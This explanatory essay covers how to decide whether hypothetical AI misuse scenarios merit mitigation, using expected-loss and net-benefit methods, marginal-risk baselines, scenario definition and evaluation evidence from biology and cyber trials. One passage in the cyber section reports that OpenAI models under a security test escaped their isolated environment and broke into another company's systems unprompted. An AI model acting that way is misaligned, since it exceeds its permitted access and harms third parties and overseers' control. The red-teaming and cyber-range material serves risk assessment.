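# How to judge whether a hypothetical AI misuse scenario merits mitigation

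## The decision and the quantities it rests on

An AI misuse scenario describes how a person or group could deliberately use an AI system to cause a specified harm. Some of these harms are already common. Fraudsters use AI to write messages and imitate voices, for example, and a bank can count cases when deciding how to respond. Other scenarios are hypothetical. Nobody has carried them out, so there is no record of how often they happen or how much damage they do. AI developers, governments and charitable funders still have to decide whether to spend money on preventing them. Their methods for deciding come largely from the economics of public spending and from industries that manage rare accidents, such as nuclear power, aviation and chemicals.

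The decision may be whether to adopt a proposed mitigation for a single scenario. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of the harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests to an AI model or a stockpile of protective masks. The decision may also be which of several scenarios to address first when the budget can't cover them all. In both cases, the drawbacks start immediately, while the benefit is an event that doesn't happen. The drawbacks include lost usefulness as well as expense, since a filter that stops a would-be attacker will also stop some honest biologists.

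Whether a misuse scenario merits mitigation depends on four factors. The first is feasibility, meaning whether anyone could carry out the scenario and whether AI makes a difference to that. An infeasible scenario has no likelihood of happening, so the other factors do not matter. If the scenario is feasible, its likelihood (how often it would happen) and severity (how much damage it would do) together give the size of the risk. The fourth factor is how much of that risk a mitigation could remove and what drawbacks it would have.

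Assessors can easily overlook how much difference AI makes, which inflates every later estimate. Baseline risk is the risk of the harm if the AI system were unavailable. Uplift is how much the system raises an actor's chance of success compared with the other tools available, and marginal risk is the risk the system adds to the baseline. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the frequency of attempts by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success causes. They do this first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimate how AI changes each term. Suppose criminals attempt an attack ten times a year, and each success does £5 million of damage. If 2% of attempts succeed without a certain model and 3% succeed with it, the baseline risk is £1 million a year and the marginal risk is £500,000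 a year. Even a perfect restriction on that model is therefore worth at most £500,000 a year. Measures outside the model, such as better defences for the victims, can also reduce the baseline.

### Three questions and a fourth

The word "risk" has no settled meaning. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that a committee of the Society for Risk Analysis worked on a definition for four years and then gave up. The most useful definition here comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), in which a risk analysis answers what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet of the scenario, its probability and a measure of its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition to AI, treating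 AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or worsens, combined with the severity of their outcomes.

Kaplan and Garrick separated two ideas that people often confuse. Frequency is the measurable result of repeated trials, while probability is a degree of confidence given the available evidence. On this view, one-off events have probabilities just as coin tosses do, even if they are unprecedented, and probabilities are needed most when data are scarce. The figures may have to be rough, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend bands as wide as an order of magnitude where there is little or no historical record.

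A harder objection is that the list of scenarios is never complete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential harms of the most advanced AI systems have neither occurred nor been imagined, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick had already answered the same objection to a 1975 American study of reactor accidents in two ways. First, analysts can add an "other" category to the list and estimate its probability from the evidence, starting with the fact that no such event has happened in all the years of operation so far. Second, every alternative to building a reactor also has unimagined scenarios, so incompleteness alone cannot determine whether to build one.

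Both replies are weaker for AI. Developers replace their models within months, so a year without incidents involving one model is weak evidence about its successor. Every option has unknowns, but releasing a new kind of system probably has more of them than holding it back. These unknowns matter less for a decision about one described scenario, because we can estimate a mitigation's value from the scenarios it is known to affect. But adding up scenarios to find a model's total risk will probably give a total that is too low.

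The three answers describe a risk but don't determine what to do about it. That decision also depends on a fourth question, what it would cost to change those answers. Kaplan and Garrick similarly argue at the end of their paper that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person accepts one only for the benefits that come with it. The comparison should therefore be between the available options, each with its own costs, benefits and risks.

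### Expected annual loss and net benefit

To set a risk against a cost, an assessor needs both in the same units. The usual measure is expected annual loss:

**Expected annual loss = yearly frequency of the harm × average loss when it happens**

The result is a sum of money per year. FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss*, the US emergency management agency's guide to its own figures, applies a version of this formula to 18 natural hazards. The agency multiplies the value of the exposed buildings, people and crops by the hazard's yearly frequency and by the share of that value the hazard has historically destroyed. It converts deaths and injuries into dollars so that it can add all the losses together. The formula is easy enough to apply to AI misuse, but the historical loss figures do not carry over, so most of the work in assessing a hypothetical harm is replacing them.

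The value of a mitigation follows by subtraction:

**Net benefit = (expected annual loss without the measure − expected annual loss with it) − yearly cost of the measure**

In an example with invented numbers, a warehouse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fire in any year, and such a fire would cost £20 million. Forklifts damage stock about ten times a year, at £4,000 a time. The owner can pay for regular wiring inspections, which would halve the chance of a fire, or for a guidance system that would prevent 60% of the forklift damage.

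| | Fire | Forklift damage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss without the measure | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| Expected annual loss with the measure | £10,000 | £16,000 |
| Loss prevented per year | £10,000 | £24,000 |
| Yearly cost of the measure | £2,000 | £35,000 |
| Net benefit per year | £8,000 | −£11,000 |

The owner should buy the inspections and accept the forklift costs, even though the expected cost of the forklifts is twice that of a fire and the fire will probably never happen. The owner doesn't need to know the chance of fire precisely, because the inspections pay for themselves at anything above 1 in 5,000 a year, their break-even probability. The £10,000 of expected fire loss that remains after the inspections is the residual risk. Safety regulators often give safety more weight than this comparison does. Under the British rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"),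 a firm must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, rather than probability times consequence, because the product makes very different situations look alike. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing £1 billion and a 1 in 10 yearly chance of losing £1 million both give an expected loss of £100,000 a year, but a medium-sized firm could survive only the smaller loss. This is a good objection, especially for AI misuse, where the scenarios that worry people most are rare and enormous. Expected loss is still useful because a budget holder has to compare the risk with a cost somehow, but the objection is a reason to report the size of the worst outcomes alongside the average.

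The formula also applies to a whole country. Bland, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Allocation*, describe an estimate of what Australia gains from its biosecurity system, the inspections and controls that keep out foreign pests and diseases. The modellers simulated 50 years of arrivals and spread, 50,000 times with the system and 50,000 times without it. They expected about A$672 billion of damage without the system and A$347 billion with it. The system itself cost A$10 billion, so the net benefit was about A$315 billion, with a 95% interval from A$156 billion to A$467 billion. The system's benefits far exceed its cost even though more than half the damage still happens. But extra spending would not bring the same average return, because inspectors open the most suspicious containers first and each further inspection is less likely to find anything.

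### Why the size of a risk does not settle the matter

Expected loss enters the net-benefit formula only through the change a measure makes to it, so a high risk alone does not justify action. For example, if the ability that makes an attack possible is already present in AI models that anyone can download and keep, a new restriction on one company's model might prevent almost nothing, however terrible the attack. When no known measure reduces a large risk, the sensible response is research, either to find a measure that works or to find out whether the risk is as large as it looks. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending, recommends research and pilot studies to reduce this sort of uncertainty.

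A low risk can also merit mitigation if it is easy to reduce. If a developer discovers a forgotten test account that bypasses its safety filters, the chance that an attacker finds it may be tiny, but closing the account takes only an afternoon. Kaplan and Garrick argue that a risk is unacceptable if someone could reduce it at small cost, while a much larger risk may be acceptable if it comes with a large enough benefit or saving.

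Governments do not always reason this way after a shock. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* examined the more than $1 trillion the United States added to domestic security spending in the decade after September 11, 2001. It estimates that, even under assumptions chosen to favour the spending, the extra measures would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year to justify their cost. It attributes the spending to a habit of planning around the worst case while neglecting its probability, which is an obvious danger with AI misuse too.

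The same logic applies to choosing which harm to tackle first. Many organisations rank their risks by size and start with the largest. Bland and colleagues object that such rankings describe threats and contain almost no information about whether a given project would be good value. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared ways of choosing in simulations. Choosing by simple risk scores achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Choosing by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the very smallest budgets. In the warehouse, the inspections prevent £5 of loss for each pound spent, while the guidance system prevents about 70p.

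Those simulations assumed that the measures did not affect one another. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that priority lists can go wrong when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated, which he thought common in practice and which is surely common with AI. Checking customers' identities might hinder a fraudster, a hacker and a would-be poisoner, so an assessor who looks at one scenario at a time will undervalue these checks. Two filters that catch the same requests are worth much less together than the sum of their separate benefits. Ranking by reduction per pound is a good first pass, but someone should then check for overlaps.

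### Who is deciding

So far, one owner has borne the costs and received the benefits. In AI they fall on different people, so a measure can be worthwhile for one decision-maker and a waste of money for another.

A developer pays to build and run its safeguards, and loses some business when they get in the way of honest customers. Most of the harm they prevent would have fallen on people outside the company, and would affect the company only through lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update that August reduced the number of biology queries passed to a less capable model by about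 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that queries about research and development in the life sciences still go to other models. Anthropic has a version with looser restrictions for vetted life scientists, but at that point it had enrolled only the first participants and was still planning to open the programme more widely. The safeguards therefore also burden researchers, and the company's accounts don't reflect this unless those researchers complain or leave. A mitigation's drawbacks are also not fixed, so a measure that fails the net-benefit test in a crude form may pass it in a more precise one.

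A government considers a wider range of effects. The UK government tells its officials to count costs and benefits to society as a whole, including businesses, households and charities, and to compare each option with what would happen if current arrangements continued. This covers both the researcher's lost afternoon and the victim's loss. But "society" here means UK residents, so a government that follows the rule strictly will undervalue measures against harms that spread across borders, such as epidemics and computer attacks.

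A philanthropic funder can count benefits to anyone, anywhere, but has a fixed pot of money. Bland and colleagues advise that a body dividing a budget among projects should count only spending from that budget as a cost. A positive net benefit isn't enough to justify a grant, because the grant has to do more good than the next best use of the money, which may have nothing to do with AI. The funder also has to ask whether the developer would have taken the measure anyway, in which case the grant would achieve nothing.

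Suppose a safeguard costs a developer £3 million a year and costs its users £2 million in lost usefulness. It prevents £10 million of expected harm to the public, £1 million of which the developer would have had to pay for in damages. The developer's net benefit is −£2 million, before counting any customers it loses. The net benefit is £5 million for a government whose residents bear all these costs and harms. A funder that paid the developer's £3 million would get £8 million of benefit, after subtracting the users' losses, and would have to compare that with what another grant could achieve.

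## Defining the scenario so that it can be assessed

"AI could help terrorists" is too vague a scenario for anyone to estimate how often it would occur or how much harm it would do. It could refer to propaganda, bomb-making or an attack on the power grid, and no single probability or mitigation covers all three. It is also already happening. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into its combat and day-to-day operations.

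Assessing the claim requires filling in seven fields. The table shows them filled in for one version of the worry, using an invented model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor and resources | A group of up to ten people with ordinary programming skills, less than £500,000 and no state backing |
| What the AI contributes | The skilled work of breaking into computer networks, which the group could not do itself |
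| Target | Any hospital or group of hospitals in the UK |
| Harm and its minimum size | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Time window | January 2027 to December 2029 |
| Release condition | Model X is on sale to the public through its developer's own service, and nobody can download its weights |
| Defences assumed | The developer's current filters and account checks, and the hospitals' current security and backups |

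Changing an entry can change the assessment. A hostile state's hackers could attack a hospital without Model X, so it would give them little uplift, whereas this group might fail without it. The release condition determines which mitigations are possible. A developer can close an account on its own service, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once people have copied them. The last field helps keep assessors from overvaluing new safeguards. If they imagine Model X with no filters, they will credit a proposed extra filter with stopping attacks that the existing filters would have stopped.

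The minimum size separates catastrophes from nuisances. The figure of 50 comes from *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has happened and work out what could have led to it. The paper also counts attacks that cause more than $1 billion of damage. Stephen Casper, who helped write it, says in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) that some laws on advanced AI use the same limits to define a critical incident or risk. A developer that adopts these limits can therefore use one assessment both for the law and for deciding on mitigation.

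### Comparing the model with what attackers already have

The completed table still doesn't show how much of the danger comes from Model X, since the group could hire a criminal or use another company's model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for working this out for open models, meaning those whose weights are widely available. The assessor first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place against it. The last three steps are to look for evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

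Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. One study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. But such information was also on the public internet, so this result alone could not show that the models added risk. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Such a study also isn't evidence of safety, though readers can easily mistake "nobody has shown a marginal risk" for "the marginal risk is low".

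They also worked through two cases themselves. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. People without technical skills could use open models adapted to depict a particular person, and the models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, where no one could withdraw them. For the automated discovery of software flaws, they found a low marginal risk, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI as well.

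The second finding may no longer hold. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when AI models' cyber risks began to materialise. The disclosures don't show how much open models in particular contributed, so they don't refute the 2024 result, but anyone relying on it now should redo the assessment. Practice also lags behind the framework. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. It adds that comparing an open model only at release is not enough, because users can later train away its protections.

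### When every increment is small

Marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several options, including human performance on the same task, the technology available at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. Model X might triple the group's chance of success compared with the tools of 2023 but add nothing compared with a rival model already on sale.

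Critics of the marginal approach worry most about moving baselines. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, and each new model raises it by a tenth compared with the models already available. The first adds 0.1 percentage points. After twenty models the chance is 6.7%, although no developer reported an increase of more than a tenth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small marginal risks could accumulate in this way until someone unknowingly releases an unacceptably dangerous system. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same argument against using existing models as the baseline, and calls the practice a slippery slope, especially for open models.

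Percentages are part of the trouble. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, absolute figures would show that the twentieth model adds about six times as much risk as the first. But they would not show the total, and they don't help when several developers release similar models at once. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and the expected annual loss from some attack is £1 million if neither model is available and £3 million if either or both are. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero because withdrawing only its own model would not reduce the expected loss, yet restricting both models would reduce it by £2 million a year.

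Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had safety policies that referred to competitors' models in this way. Such a policy may let a developer relax its safeguards once a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Meta's February 2025 policy reserved its most serious category for models without which the attack would not happen, and neither model in the example would qualify. Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer can judge a rival's safeguards well enough to know when relaxing its own is harmless. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting a company reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

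The objection is right about the combined risk from all models, but today's models are still the right baseline for some purposes. A developer deciding whether to restrict Model X has to account for rival models, or it will overestimate what the restriction would prevent. Judging whether the combined risk has become too high requires a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used. It asks them to specify the baseline and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. An assessment should therefore report risk against both baselines. A single developer can do little about the combined risk, so the comparison with the fixed baseline is mainly useful to governments, which can impose rules on every company at once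 or pay for better defences.

### Searching for scenarios

Scenarios usually come from whatever somebody happened to worry about. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems. The scenarios they consider are therefore weighted towards familiar dangers. *Dark Speculation* calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. To counter it, the paper proposes that analysts deliberately generate and refine scenarios of catastrophe.

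Wisakanto and colleagues offer a more structured search, adapted from the probabilistic risk assessments that engineers carry out for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power system's generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide so neatly into parts. Assessors instead begin with a taxonomy of the AI system's aspects, such as its capabilities, the subjects it knows about and its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do). They sample hazards across these aspects and across the areas of society that could be harmed. For each hazard, they trace the causal path forward from a capability to the harm it could lead to, and backward from a harm to what it would require. They also write down their evidence and assumptions so that others can find weaknesses in the reasoning.

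In the hospital scenario, an assessor might keep the capability and change the target to water companies, or keep the target and replace network intrusion with voice imitation. Working methodically, the assessor will notice gaps that a brainstorm would miss. The taxonomy may still be incomplete, however. Ten capabilities, ten subjects and ten areas of harm already give a thousand combinations, so most of them will get a rough guess at best.

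### Detailed and vivid scenarios

One drawback of working with scenarios is that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The effect was smaller for a forecast of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which averaged 0.22% alone and 0.36% when a steep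 rise in oil prices was added.

This is called the conjunction error, and it shows when an estimate goes up as the story gets longer. Sometimes an assessor does learn from a story about a route to the harm that they had overlooked. But then their estimate for the harm by any route should also rise and stay at least as high as their estimate for the story. Assessors can guard against the error by estimating how likely the broad outcome is before anyone tells the story, and then asking what share of such outcomes would happen as the story describes. Counting cases may also help. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people made the error when asked what percentage of men in a health survey fitted each description, but only 25% did when asked how many out of 100 men.

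The seven fields also add conditions, which lowers the scenario's probability, so the entries in the table are mostly limits and ranges, such as "up to ten people" and "any hospital". Naming the hospital and the month would make the scenario more gripping but almost useless for a decision, because the safeguards under discussion would work much the same way in any month.

A vivid scenario can also stand in for a whole family of scenarios, as attacks with biological or chemical weapons usually do in discussions of AI and terrorism. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as similar in importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important terrorist uses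 of AI, and that the overall effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. These uses need separate estimates, but they don't necessarily deserve equal importance, since a single rare attack could kill more people than many common ones.

Substituting one vivid attack for a whole family of scenarios can distort a decision in either direction. If experts show that the attack is infeasible, people may dismiss the whole family, and if a filter would block it, they may credit the filter with preventing attacks it would not affect. A conclusion about "AI-enabled terrorism" is a sign of this problem if all the evidence concerns one weapon. An assessor can check by changing one field of the scenario at a time and asking whether the proposed mitigation would still work.

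### Scenarios that could turn out wrong

A definition can also be so loose that no evidence could count against it. AI is becoming part of everyday software, and before long almost every attacker will have used it for something, if only to translate a message. If a definition of "AI-enabled attack" counts any attack in which the attackers used AI, almost every attack will then seem to confirm the scenario. Leaving out the time window has a similar effect, because even a decade without an attack wouldn't show that the scenario was wrong. An assessor can check for this problem by asking the person proposing the scenario what finding would lower their estimate. For Model X, one such finding would be that, in a controlled test, people like those in the table got no further with the model than without it.

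The Belfer pre-mortem addresses loosely defined scenarios by ending with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur, along with two illustrative scenarios. One prediction, as Casper described it to Pazzanese, is that a very large attack will probably involve either an open model or a poorly safeguarded closed model (a closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private). An attack of that size carried out with the help of a well-safeguarded closed model would count against the prediction.

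This is much better than "AI could help terrorists", but after an attack, almost any closed model that had helped would look poorly safeguarded. The prediction needs a definition of "poorly safeguarded" written in advance, such as a model whose filters outside testers had already publicly defeated. Predictions about how the first attack will happen also can't be checked until it occurs, which is too late for a decision about preventing it, so earlier signs are more useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends revising forecasts in response to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own. For the hospital scenario, a comparable trigger would be the first confirmed case of a small, unskilled group using a public model to get into a hospital's network, even if nobody was harmed.

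## Testing whether AI makes the harm feasible

The hospital scenario depends on whether Model X can break into networks for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. Evidence on whether a model can do such things varies widely in strength. A tester may have coaxed one alarming answer out of a model, or investigators may have caught a gang using it, and headline writers often treat the two alike.

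Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, sort the evidence into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

| Stage | Question | Usual methods | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Experts or other AI models try to make it do so | Test performance | Set the scenario aside for now, provided the testers tried hard enough |
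| Performance | How well does it do this, compared with the alternatives? | Benchmarks, experiments, cost models | Estimate how much risk the system adds | Treat the added risk as small for the models and users in the test |
| Observed use | Does anyone use it for this? | Account monitoring, investigations, incident databases | Correct the scenario and estimate how often it happens | Change little, since attackers hide what they do |

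### What each stage can show

Testing for plausibility usually means red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get the system to perform the harmful task. One success is enough to show that the harm is plausible. Success on a harmless task of the same kind also counts, since a model that can do it can probably do the dangerous version too. Developers can run these tests before release, while they can still change their plans.

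A failure is harder to interpret, because a model may have abilities that nobody has found a way to bring out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. A better prompt, an extra software tool or more attempts might turn the failure into a success. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by training a copy of the model for the task. If even that copy fails, the ordinary version is unlikely to succeed. Testers can also leave a safety margin by counting a near miss as a success.

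Performance tests measure whether the system would be useful to an attacker. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are cheap and easy to repeat. Experiments cost more but come closer to real conditions. In one that Goldstein and Sastry describe, the researchers Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often, so someone could plausibly use AI to fake a wave of public opinion. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment for a terrorist attack, so testers use harmless substitute tasks, with volunteers in place of terrorists. Cost also matters, because few criminals will bother with a model that is expensive, unreliable and no better at writing malware than the tools they already have.

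Observed use is the only direct evidence of what attackers want. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to avoid detection. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest recording what people used the system for, who they were and how often they did it, since any of these may differ from the scenario. For a hypothetical scenario, the useful evidence is partial, such as accounts a developer has banned for asking suspicious questions. Finding no such accounts should barely lower an estimate of the threat, particularly for models people run on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask.

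### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for part of the work of producing a virus. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

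Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI models (5.2%). The difference was far from statistically significant, although forecasters had expected the models to help a great deal.

The result rules out less than it seems to. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have swung the outcome because so few people succeeded. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from using the models.

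On the finer measures, participants who had the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners somewhat, but nearly all the beginners still failed to complete the core tasks in a fully equipped laboratory.

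### How long the null result stays valid

People who accepted the result disagreed about its cause. Some thought the participants lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Both explanations fit what happened in 2025, but they lead to different expectations for later years, because a new model can avoid its predecessor's mistakes more easily than it can give someone hands-on skill.

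Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the cause in the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, focused on one core task, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 participants in the model group as having passed this step. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29), compared with the 21% (12 out of 56) that the original count implied.

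This was partly because the models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. They also found that the older models were much worse at handling poorly written questions, the kind beginners tend to ask.

Sixty people in the model group requested materials. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) completed the task. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it. This rough estimate is probably too high, since people who need more help with planning may also do worse in the laboratory, and it covers only one task. Practical skill was also an obstacle, since the other 17 failed despite having a workable plan.

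Only a new trial can show whether 2026 models would help beginners finish the whole sequence. But the reanalysis greatly shortens how long anyone can rely on the old trial. To the extent that bad advice caused the null result, that result held only until a developer released a model that gave better advice, whereas it might have held for years if clumsiness had been the only cause. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Anyone who cites the trial in December 2026 as evidence about current models is relying on results from models that are well over a year old.

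### Faster results in cyber

Researchers can measure progress in computer intrusion much more often, because the tests run automatically. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company and takes 32 steps to complete. No model had completed it before April 2026. Then, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range.

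These networks had no active defences, and the attacker started with a foothold inside, so the results were weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected target. AISI therefore built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An assessor who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have called such an attack infeasible, and would have had no sign from its failures that its successors would succeed so consistently.

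For the hospital scenario, this establishes plausibility and largely establishes performance, since the models did the kind of work that the group can't do itself. But AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, while the scenario assumes that Model X's filters are working. Breaking into a hospital's network also doesn't by itself kill or injure 50 people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats scores on The Last Ones as the best public proxy for this kind of ability, but warns that they don't directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

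Some evidence now comes from real incidents, not just simulations. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes how OpenAI models undergoing a security test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This wasn't misuse, because nobody had told the models to do it, but the defences they broke through were real.

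In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Attackers may be slow to change their methods, developers' restrictions may be working, or victims may not have noticed the attacks. The lack of an observed rise is a reason to lower estimates of how often such attacks currently happen, but it doesn't show that the scenario is infeasible.

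### Why benchmark scores and uplift come apart

According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A few months later, one group in Active Site's trial had access to the same model but did no better overall than the group without it.

Part of the explanation is saturation, where models score so highly on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. Benchmarks were good for ruling out risks when models scored below experts, because developers then had some reason to think a model wouldn't help much with expert work. Now that models beat the experts, a high score is compatible with anything from slight help to a great deal. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that every model it tested beat the median human expert on every task. All the tasks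 were computer-based, so even a perfect score wouldn't establish whether a model helps with physical lab work.

People also fail to get the best out of a model. Experts write benchmark questions in the right technical vocabulary, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model diagnose what went wrong. It isn't clear that using the models more would have helped, since heavier users did no better than lighter ones on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check.

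Weak elicitation affects automated tests as well. When AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, it caps them at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare results over time. It allowed up to 100 million on its ranges, but it thinks performance would probably have kept improving beyond that, and a determined attacker has no reason to stay within either limit.

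Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because its videos show someone's hands at work. In the cyber tests, the model did the work itself from start to finish, which is one reason those results are a better guide to real ability.

Other barriers lie outside the model. Active Site gave its participants a laboratory and materials, and paid them to attend. A real attacker would have to want to cause the harm and obtain the equipment without attracting attention. CSIS describes another study in which people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. CSIS notes that this study tested whether people could write protocols, not whether they could produce anything.

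*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. The protocol study supports the claim that AI removes one obstacle for beginners. How much closer this brings them to causing harm depends on the remaining obstacles, which are the main subject of the debate about biological risk.

### The case against AI-enabled biological risk

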